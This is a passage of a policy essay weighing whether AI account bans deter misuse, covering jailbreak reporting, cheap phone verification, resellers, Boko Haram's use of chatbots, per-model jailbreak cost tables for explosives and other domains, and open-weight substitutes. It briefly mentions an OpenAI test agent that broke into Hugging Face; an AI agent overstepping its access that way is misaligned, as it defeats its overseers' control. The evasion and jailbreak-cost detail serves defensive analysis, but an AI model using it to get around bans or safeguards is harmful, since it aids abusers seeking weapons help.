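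Sangfor got its examples of new jailbreaks from customer feedback, its own red team, recent research papers and security forums. Researchers who publish can therefore help a developer they have never contacted. But a company that can collect examples from its own customers needs outside researchers less, which weakens the claim that developers lose much by deterring them.

Reports can also lead large developers to fix problems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers led Anthropic to train a filter that blocks the technique they described in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Several weaker models could do everything the technique had gotten Fable 5 to do, so the fix probably prevented little harm. Amazon is also a partner of Anthropic, so a usage policy is less likely to deter its researchers than outsiders.

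A fix is also worth less when many other flaws remain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. If an abuser has hundreds of others to choose from, closing one jailbreak may delay them by only an afternoon. The finding also suggests that those two developers lacked fixes more than discoveries. A fix that covers a whole family of jailbreaks would achieve more, but the studies by Peng and colleagues and Ming and colleagues don't show how many such families exist.

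Peng and colleagues warn that quick fixes are a poor defense when a single answer can do great harm, because a developer that learns about jailbreaks by watching abusers may learn too late. A good-faith researcher can report the same jailbreak before anyone has used it to hurt people. Researchers' reports are therefore hardest to replace on subjects such as weapons, where researchers also have the most reasons to avoid testing.

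## How easily a banned abuser gets another account

The asymmetric deterrence argument assumes that a determined abuser who loses an account can easily get another. How easy this is depends on what the developer blocks along with the account. If the developer blocks only an email address, the abuser may be back within minutes, but if it blocks a passport, the abuser may need another person's help to return.

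### What a developer can attach a ban to

A developer that closes an account can recognize the person later only by something they had to provide or couldn't help revealing. An email address is the weakest identifier, because addresses are free. A phone number costs a little, because it requires a SIM card. A payment card is harder to replace, because a bank has usually checked who its customer is and most people have only a few cards. Developers can also recognize a device or an internet connection from technical details that a browser or app reveals, though blocking one may shut out other people who share it. An identity document is the strongest identifier, because few people have more than two or three and all of them show the same face.

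| What the ban attaches to | What the abuser needs to return | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A new address | Nothing |
| Phone number | A new number | From a few cents to a few dollars |
| Payment card | A card the developer hasn't blocked | Low for a group, higher for one person |
| Device or connection | A different device or connection | Up to the price of a computer |
| Identity document | Another person's identity | Probably the highest, with a risk of prosecution |

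Only the phone prices come from measurements. The other costs are rough judgments.

Large developers use the stronger ties sparingly. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people no longer have to verify a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. They have to verify one only to generate their first API key, the credential that lets a program send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also "occasionally" asks some users for a government ID.

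Anthropic has gone further by asking some users to verify their identity. Its *Identity verification on Claude* tells individuals to have a physical government-issued photo ID ready and warns that they may also need to take a live selfie. These checks began in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. But Anthropic says they cover "a few use cases", so many of its users have probably never shown it an ID.

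Someone banned from ChatGPT may therefore be able to return without a new phone number or an ID. However, OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can block accounts related to one it has disabled. The article, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), doesn't explain how OpenAI decides that two accounts are related. Stricter checks would also turn away some honest customers, so a company that competes for users has a reason to keep signing up easy.

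Bans that attach to more than an email address do seem to make it harder to return. Longpre and colleagues described suspended researchers who found it "not trivial" to open new accounts after companies blocked their cards and email addresses. This is the most direct evidence against the premise, but it is unclear how many of them tried to return or succeeded.

Blocking payment cards may also keep banned researchers out more effectively than banned abusers, who are more willing to give false details or use somebody else's card. That would weaken the critics' claim that accounts are easy to replace, but support their complaint that bans fall on the wrong people.

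### The price of a phone check

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that presents the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, shops and dating apps. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and calculated the index from four of them at a time.

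According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average verification in the year to July 2025 cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

The university's announcement gives no price for an account with an AI developer, and a verified number is only one part of an account. Some purchases also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a working verification at the average American price would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and less than $0.30 from the second.

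Prices this low make it harder to argue that bans deter even casual abusers. In the earlier example, the casual abuser stood to gain $20 and to lose an account worth $50. If replacing the account costs only $1.24, that person goes ahead even when a ban is certain. Having to sign up again or losing a paid subscription might still deter some people, but the phone check adds very little deterrence.

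Regulation can raise the price, but not very far. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Japan's average price is about 60 times Russia's but still under $5. A developer that accepts phone numbers from every country gets only the protection that the cheapest country offers.

Extra demand seems to have a modest effect on account prices. The researchers looked at the 30 days before each of 61 national elections, when they suspect that influence campaigns need more accounts. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, but they found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. If AI developers began closing many more accounts, the demand for replacements might not raise prices much either.

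### Access through resellers and pooled accounts

A banned person may not need another account. Unofficial resellers hold accounts with developers and sell access to the models. A customer sends a prompt to the reseller, which forwards it to the developer under the reseller's own credentials and passes back the answer. The developer sees one account that carries many customers' prompts. If the developer closes that account, the reseller has to find another, but the abuser may notice only a short interruption.

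Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied this market through the code that accompanies research papers. In their initial sample of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. They then widened the search and found 17 resellers in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

The customers the study found were the researchers who wrote these papers. Most worked in places such as China, where some developers don't sell access, and they were apparently trying to avoid high prices and regional restrictions. The study therefore shows that unofficial access is easy to buy, but it doesn't show how many abusers buy it.

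Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers. Of the 24 resold versions, 11 failed a check on whether they were the model the seller claimed, and another three differed substantially from the official ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical test correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

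An abuser who needs reliable instructions might therefore get wrong ones without knowing it. A substitute model may also be easier to misuse. In the safety tests, the resellers' answers ranged from slightly less harmful than the official ones to nearly twice as harmful. Four of the 17 resellers had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing, so a regular customer would sometimes have to find a new one even if developers did nothing.

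Software that can use several accounts is also becoming common. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that let other programs use the free access meant for people on a chatbot's website or app. Most of these projects (93.0%) were created in 2026. The paper traced 1,588 routes from the projects to 64 AI services, and on 304 of those routes (19.1%) the software could select among accounts or rotate through them.

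Operators rotate accounts to use one free allowance after another. Hou and colleagues excluded misuse that consists only of generating forbidden content, so their figures don't measure the kind of abuse that safeguards are meant to stop. But a pool of accounts, whatever its purpose, also protects well against bans, since an operator with 20 accounts loses 5% of its capacity when a developer closes one. The other four-fifths of the routes showed no rotation, and some may stop working after a single ban.

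The projects also show that a written rule can do little by itself. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or resale. Hundreds of people published the software anyway, though nobody knows how many more would have done so without the rules.

Some operations use far more accounts than this. In February 2026 Anthropic reported campaigns to copy its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The campaigns needed that many because copying a model this way requires collecting a great many of its answers to train another model on. This is strong evidence that well-funded organizations can get many accounts. It is weaker evidence about someone who wants help with a single attack, who probably has much less money but may need only one account.

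Adam Gleave of FAR.AI thinks it is too early for account bans to provide much assurance. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a mid-2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that people "can just make new accounts" and were doing so on an industrial scale. For example, Gleave said that Anthropic doesn't let people in China open Claude accounts, but everyone Gleave knows there has one because marketplaces resell them.

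A marketplace that can supply people who know the head of an AI safety organization can probably supply a banned abuser too, although those people are hardly typical and were getting around a regional restriction, not a ban for abuse. Their purchases may even make it easier for abusers to get accounts, because ordinary buyers keep the marketplaces in business.

### Boko Haram's supplied accounts

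The most detailed evidence about how determined abusers replace accounts comes from *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published it in July 2026. The study was based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine.

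The former members told Juelich that both major factions had used AI to work on weapons and explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a training session that a former commander remembered, where outsiders coached dozens of members around a big screen.

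Foreign trainers linked to Islamic State gave these users laptops, encrypted connections, online accounts and paid subscriptions, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people, which managed accounts on several platforms with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed their questions to commanders or to these teams.

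The users switched accounts when a company blocked one, when using one began to seem risky, and after some refusals. Other people had paid for the accounts and helped set them up, so losing one hardly affected the person typing. One commander called the restrictions manageable. This is very close to what the premise predicts, and the cost of an account hardly mattered because the group had organized its supply in advance.

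The study depends on what former members remembered and chose to tell. They could describe changing accounts, but they couldn't know how many accounts the companies had closed or missed. Bans may sometimes have caused delays that they didn't think worth mentioning. Juelich also didn't measure exactly how much AI had improved the group's abilities.

Most of the use dates from 2024, although some continued until mid-2025. That was before Anthropic began its ID checks, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since. Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would work against the newer safeguards.

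Boko Haram's arrangement may also have made its accounts easier to link to each other. If one contact paid for a whole team's subscriptions, the accounts might have shared payment details, and a developer that found one could have found the others. OpenAI's practice of blocking related accounts would be more useful against such a group than closing accounts one at a time, but less useful against suppliers who kept their accounts separate.

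Other extremists seem to have to watch their spending. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, saw extremists on the messaging app Telegram sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A ban might bother these people more than it bothered Boko Haram, though each of them would lose only a share of the subscription price.

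### Identity checks and deposits

ID checks make an account harder to replace because people can't easily get another identity. In April 2025 Rimjhim Singh reported that OpenAI might require organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Even if OpenAI never blocked the ID, an abuser with only one could verify only about four organizations a year.

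The check identifies the person who opens the account, who may not be the one writing the prompts. A reseller could pass it once and then serve hundreds of customers. To keep banned abusers out, the developer would also have to find resellers and close their accounts. The developer would at least know which resellers it had banned, and they would struggle to return under the same names.

ID checks also burden honest users. Anthropic says the outside company that runs its checks holds the images of IDs and faces, and that Anthropic uses the data only to confirm people's identities. Some people will still not want to hand over a passport, particularly if they study extremism or live under a hostile government. A ban tied to a researcher's passport could also be permanent. The check would add to the penalty for people who already lose the most from a ban, while an abuser might still be able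 to buy access from someone else.

Gleave suggested requiring a deposit instead of proof of identity. Users might have to deposit $500 before using a developer's latest model, then spend that money on normal use. A banned user would lose whatever was left, so repeatedly opening new accounts would become expensive.

The invented figures from the expected-penalty model show why a deposit might suit researchers better than ID checks. The table adds a full $500 deposit to each person's loss and changes nothing else.

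| | Private benefit | Loss without deposit | Loss with deposit | Chance of a ban | Expected loss with deposit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith researcher | $1,000 | $20,000 | $20,500 | 10% | $2,050 | Stops |
| Determined abuser | $500 | $50 | $550 | 60% | $330 | Goes ahead |
| Casual abuser | $20 | $50 | $550 | 60% | $330 | Stops |

The deposit multiplies the abusers' loss from a ban by 11 but increases the researcher's by only 2.5%. The abusers become much easier to deter, although none of the three decisions changes at these odds. The determined abuser would previously have gone ahead even if a ban were certain, but now stops if the chance of a ban is above 91%. The casual abuser now stops if it is above about 4%, compared with 40% before. The deposit matters most where accounts are nearly free, because the casual abuser would otherwise lose almost nothing from a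 ban.

A deposit protects the developer only while some of it remains. A user who has spent $450 of a $500 deposit has only $50 left to lose, so the deposit soon does much less to deter heavy users. A reseller with 100 customers could recover the whole $500 by charging each of them $5. A group that gets its subscriptions from Islamic State might ask it to pay the deposit too.

Some students would also find $500 too much to put down, even if they would eventually have spent it. The deposit might therefore exclude the unaffiliated researchers whom the prohibition probably deters most. A developer could waive it for people who gave their names, so users could choose between giving up some privacy and tying up some money. Gleave said that the problem was "definitely not solved yet".

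### Which abusers can return

The premise is most accurate for organized groups with money and outside help, such as Boko Haram's factions and the organizations behind the copying campaigns. It also seems accurate for individuals who are willing to use a reseller and accept some uncertainty about which model they are getting. Casual abusers of free services can also return easily, so defenders can't rely on bans to stop them, though some will give up because they can't be bothered to start again.

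A person acting alone who needs something the developer keeps behind an ID check is in a much weaker position. They may have only one usable document and no supplier, and a reseller may offer them an inferior model under a false name. Steph Guerra of the research organization RAND made a similar distinction in a report on defenses against biological threats, which ADF Magazine quotes. Guerra wrote that cutting off key materials and information may disrupt "a lone individual with limited resources", while a well-funded group is a harder target and may respond more to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

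Banned users can return easily largely because of decisions that developers could change. OpenAI stopped requiring a phone number for ChatGPT. Anthropic could extend its ID checks to more users, and either company could try deposits. The premise therefore describes account bans as companies enforce them in 2026. It doesn't show that bans would fail no matter how developers enforced them. Developers could also adopt stricter checks without a written rule against jailbreak attempts.

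The most useful figure would be the share of banned users who return under light checks and under strict ones. Developers could estimate it from the accounts they link to banned users, although they would miss the people who hide best. No large developer appears to have published such an estimate.

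## Whether abusers move to other models

A banned abuser who doesn't get another account can still take the same request to a different model. If that model helps just as much, the ban has moved the harm without reducing it. Criminologists call it displacement when blocked offenders move to another target, place or method.

### The difference a ban makes

When a blocked abuser moves, the ban prevents only the difference between the harm that person could have done with the blocked model and the harm they can do with the best substitute. Not everyone moves, so for the average abuser

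Harm prevented = H<sub>B</sub> − m × H<sub>S</sub>

where H<sub>B</sub> is the harm possible with the blocked model, H<sub>S</sub> is the harm possible with the substitute, and m is the share of blocked abusers who move to it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 abusers would each do $10,000 of harm with the blocked model and $7,000 with the substitute. If all 100 move, banning them prevents $300,000 of harm, not $1 million. If only 60 move and the rest give up, it prevents $580,000. Critics of the prohibition assume that nearly all determined abusers would move and that the substitute would serve them nearly as well. The evidence about the quality of the substitutes is much better than the evidence about how many people move.

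H<sub>B</sub> is the harm an abuser can do with the blocked model despite its safeguards. If an abuser has spent weeks failing to get anything useful from a well-defended model, H<sub>B</sub> is close to zero, and a ban that prompts them to try a model with weaker safeguards could increase harm. A ban prevents the most harm when the blocked model is very capable and easy to jailbreak, and no other model is both.

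A small difference in ability can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and any failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the attack 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it only 12% of the time. But if both models can easily do everything the abuser needs, the better model's higher scores on difficult tests make no difference.

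### Closed models with weaker safeguards

An abuser can find a more helpful model without downloading anything. In July 2026 Adam Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tried the same jailbreaks on the flagship models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains.

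A random search through 1,000 combinations of techniques found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $58 and $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers are 95% confident that finding one for either model this way, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, the totals rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini but stayed at zero for the other two.

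The averages are the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An abuser needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it is reliable, so the researchers also estimated the cost of finding and confirming one in each domain.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
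| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

For someone who wants help with explosives, moving from Claude Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 cuts the estimated cost from over $14,200 to $164. This person would lose little if Anthropic banned them, because its safeguards had probably already refused them and a competitor's might not. They would lose more if they were banned from Grok, but they could still use Gemini for about $150 extra.

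In biology, by contrast, the search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so a blocked abuser would gain little by switching between them. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that this is partly because developers began their work on safeguards with biology. If so, the makers of Grok and Gemini could probably close much of the gap in the other domains, and a ban by Anthropic or OpenAI would then be more useful.

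The prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. These attacks cost more but can work better against strong safeguards. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

Some of the models are already out of date. By October Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of capability (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards are as weak as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, an abuser who switched to it from Claude would lose hardly any capability.

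In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI predicts that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, attract attention or find one that works. The prices show that such a search could succeed cheaply, but FAR.AI offers no data on how many people would carry it out.

### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI had already tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request made directly. But three different jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Each jailbreak took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work.

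The safeguards on open-weight models generally seem easy to break. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break its safeguards, whereas a determined expert may need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

The testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company can close accounts. A ban there would achieve very little, because the user could run the same weights privately or use another company that hosts them. The best substitute is then the same model, so H<sub>S</sub> equals H<sub>B</sub>, and the ban prevents harm only by people who don't make the effort to switch. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that banning users requires control over access to the model. A developer permanently gives up that control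 when it releases the weights. It also can't fix copies already downloaded.

Running a large model privately takes some effort. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Storing them at even half a byte each would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most abusers would therefore have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company, and these suppliers can also close their accounts. But an abuser who loses one supplier of an open-weight model can look for another, while a closed model is available from a few companies at most.

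Cost is unlikely to stop abusers from moving to other models. AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks and estimated that each run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the attack as GLM-5.2 or the Claude models, but an abuser could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### How far the open models lag

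If open-weight models were as capable as closed ones, account bans would do very little against anyone willing to switch. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

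The gap is a little larger on other general measures. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make open models look like better substitutes than they are.

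An abuser needs help with a particular task, though, and the gap varies greatly from one task to another. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, with leading American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. These are some of the scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), out of 100:

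| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits for browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Someone who needs established science explained would lose almost nothing by switching to GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 is much worse at breaking into browsers, scoring about half as much as GPT-5.5 and little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview.

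These figures probably overstate what an abuser would lose by switching models, because CAISI measured the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, and an ordinary customer has to get past those safeguards. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, so it may be more useful to a criminal than a more capable model that usually refuses.

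A jailbreak might also make the closed model worse at the task. Gleave described one study in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but said that later work by Anthropic researchers found almost no such loss in newer models. Abusers who jailbreak a leading closed model today can therefore probably use most of its ability, so they have more to lose from a ban than they did a few years ago.

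In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that by October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened.

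A model that is months behind the best ones can still do harm. Software companies sometimes publish a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. An abuser who wants only this kind of help doesn't need a better model, so a ban from Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't prevent the attack.

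There is less evidence about biology. The safety organization SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. For biology, an open-weight model looks like a more promising substitute than another company's closed one. Neither AISI nor CAISI measured how well open-weight models help with chemical weapons or explosives.

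These lags mean that bans delay access to any given ability more than they prevent it. An abuser who loses access to a closed model in December can probably download something about as good by the following summer. The delay still has some value. AISI says it gives defenders time to prepare, and by summer the closed models will have improved again. Bans can therefore keep the most advanced abilities from abusers, but they offer little protection against uses that last year's models could already support.

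### Moonshot's attempt to make a worse substitute

Developers of open-weight models can reduce H<sub>S</sub> by making their models less useful to abusers. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, so the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

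With K3.1 Pro, abusers still got a much better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. The British and American institutes had found K3 far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3.1 Pro improved so much on K3 that this finding is weak evidence about the substitutes available in December.

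The removal also matters less when abusers can use other models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could switch to it. Moonshot therefore reduced the best score available to abusers by at most 4.8 percentage points, not 9.5. To reduce H<sub>S</sub> much further, DeepSeek and other developers would have to do the same.

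### Displacement in ordinary crime

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested critics' long-standing argument that crime prevention leads to displacement, meaning that blocked offenders go elsewhere. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit through measures such as locks, cameras and better lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell outside the area or type of crime that the measure targeted. In 13 studies they could compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented, and the amount that moved was usually smaller.

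This counts against assuming that everyone who is blocked will move to another model. The 26% is a share of observations, not of offenders, so it can't be used as the value of m.

Moving is also easier with software. A burglar who gives up on a well-lit street has to find another that is close, familiar and poorly protected, while an abuser can paste the same request into another chatbot within minutes. A jailbreak may not work on the new model, but abusers can look for a model with weaker safeguards. Displacement is therefore probably more common among AI abusers than among burglars, particularly when the substitute is another company's chatbot. Switching to an open-weight model that needs rented hardware takes more effort.

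Part of the criminological explanation may still apply to casual abusers. Some crimes happen because there is an opportunity, and people who only wanted to see what a chatbot would tell them may lose interest when it stops answering. Some may also assume that every company will ban them. This would resemble Guerette and Bowers's finding that some measures reduced crime more widely by discouraging offenders even in places they didn't cover.

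The comparison is least reassuring for rare, extreme harms, where the few people who find a good substitute could do more damage than all those who give up would have done. Evaluations of cameras and street lighting measure ordinary crimes, so they provide little evidence about such people.

### Which models abusers choose

Abusers continue to use closed models despite their safeguards and bans, which suggests that open-weight models are not good enough for all of them. Timm and colleagues list cases that include lone attackers, Boko Haram and a state espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The state's hackers used Claude even though they could certainly have afforded to run an open-weight model.

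These abusers may have stayed with closed models because they found them more capable or more convenient. If so, a ban would leave them worse off even if they could switch, which would support the defenders of bans. But they may also have stayed because bans hardly bothered them. Boko Haram's members used several companies' chatbots and had outsiders supplying their accounts, so they had little reason to look for a model that nobody could ban them from. When bans are this easy to get around, an abuser's staying with closed models doesn't show that the substitutes are poor.

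The known cases are also a biased sample. A company that runs a closed model can observe misuse, disrupt it, and describe it in a public threat report. When somebody misuses a downloaded model on a private machine, no developer sees it. Closed models would therefore dominate the reports even if most abusers had already moved to open ones.

Threat reports are better evidence that banned people came back than that they left. If a company links a new account to an old one, it knows the ban didn't keep the abuser away. If it sees nothing more, the abuser may have given up, moved to a competitor or returned without being recognized. For example, Gleave mentioned on the podcast that Google disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Stopping that operation doesn't show which model, if any, the attacker used next. Developers could learn more by comparing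 their records of banned accounts, but they would still miss people who moved to private copies of open-weight models.

Some of the clearest examples of switching come from people with legitimate aims. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI's investigators used an open-weight model to analyze how one of the company's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because closed models refused to help. Timm and colleagues also used open-weight models to rate the harmful requests for their tests because closed models often refused. These people had the skill, money and motivation to switch, as many determined abusers do. Their experience supports the premise that a determined person can change models, but it doesn't show that the typical abuser will.

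Gleave argued that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards now in use, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Abusers may stay with closed models today partly because some are still easy to jailbreak and most bans are easy to evade. If so, developers can't assume that abusers would stay under stricter enforcement.

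## How account bans raise the cost and limit the scale of attacks

An abuser who can open another account or find another model still has to spend time doing it. The case for account bans holds if some abusers give up and the rest get less done, even if no one is kept out for good. According to *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an essay from the American advocacy group ARI, security aims to make attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries avoid them or fail, not to make them impossible. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) similarly says the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4 are meant to make models "harder to use for catastrophic harm".

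Boko Haram's success in replacing its accounts doesn't refute this, because a person working alone would struggle to match the group's outside help.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the effect of its safeguards, including bans, on the risk of large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Because the developer in the paper is hypothetical, the paper provides a method for estimating what bans achieve but no evidence that they achieve much.

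### Measuring what a ban costs

The hypothetical developer verifies users' identities and runs filters that block and log harmful requests and answers. It temporarily suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. To test these measures, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records each tester's total after each hour of work.

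If the developer enforced bans during this test, testers would keep losing their accounts and spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be more erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore split the test in two. In the main evaluation, nobody loses an account, but the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. In a separate ban evaluation, another red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and the time this takes determines the penalty. Because testers can't break the law, experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal might be. The developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for each set of identity checks.

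Neither side of the argument knows how long a ban delays someone. An evaluation of bans would measure this, but no large developer appears to have published one, and the figures developers do publish are of little help. Anthropic (2026) reports closing 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Neither figure shows how many of the accounts belonged to people who had already lost one, or how many of those people had tried to jailbreak a model.

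In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals, about one for every 28 bans, and reversed 1,700 of its decisions. The low rate of appeals could mean that most banned users knew they had broken the rules, or that they found it easier to open another account than to appeal.

### From lost days to risk

Clymer and colleagues turn time into risk by combining two estimates. A time-cost curve gives the chance that someone who has spent a certain time on a harmful project will succeed, and a willingness-to-pay distribution describes how long people will keep trying. They study novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count a project as a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

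The risk without any AI assistant is then

R<sub>none</sub> = a × D × ∫ p<sub>none</sub>(t) f<sub>T</sub>(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from each success, p<sub>none</sub>(t) is the chance of success after t days without AI, and f<sub>T</sub>(t) describes how many people stop after t days. The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up early and people who persist. The risk with a safeguarded assistant has the same form:

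R<sub>post</sub> = a × D × ∫ p<sub>post</sub>(t) f<sub>T</sub>(t) dt

The difference between them is the harm that the assistant adds, which the paper calls uplift:

U = R<sub>post</sub> − R<sub>none</sub>

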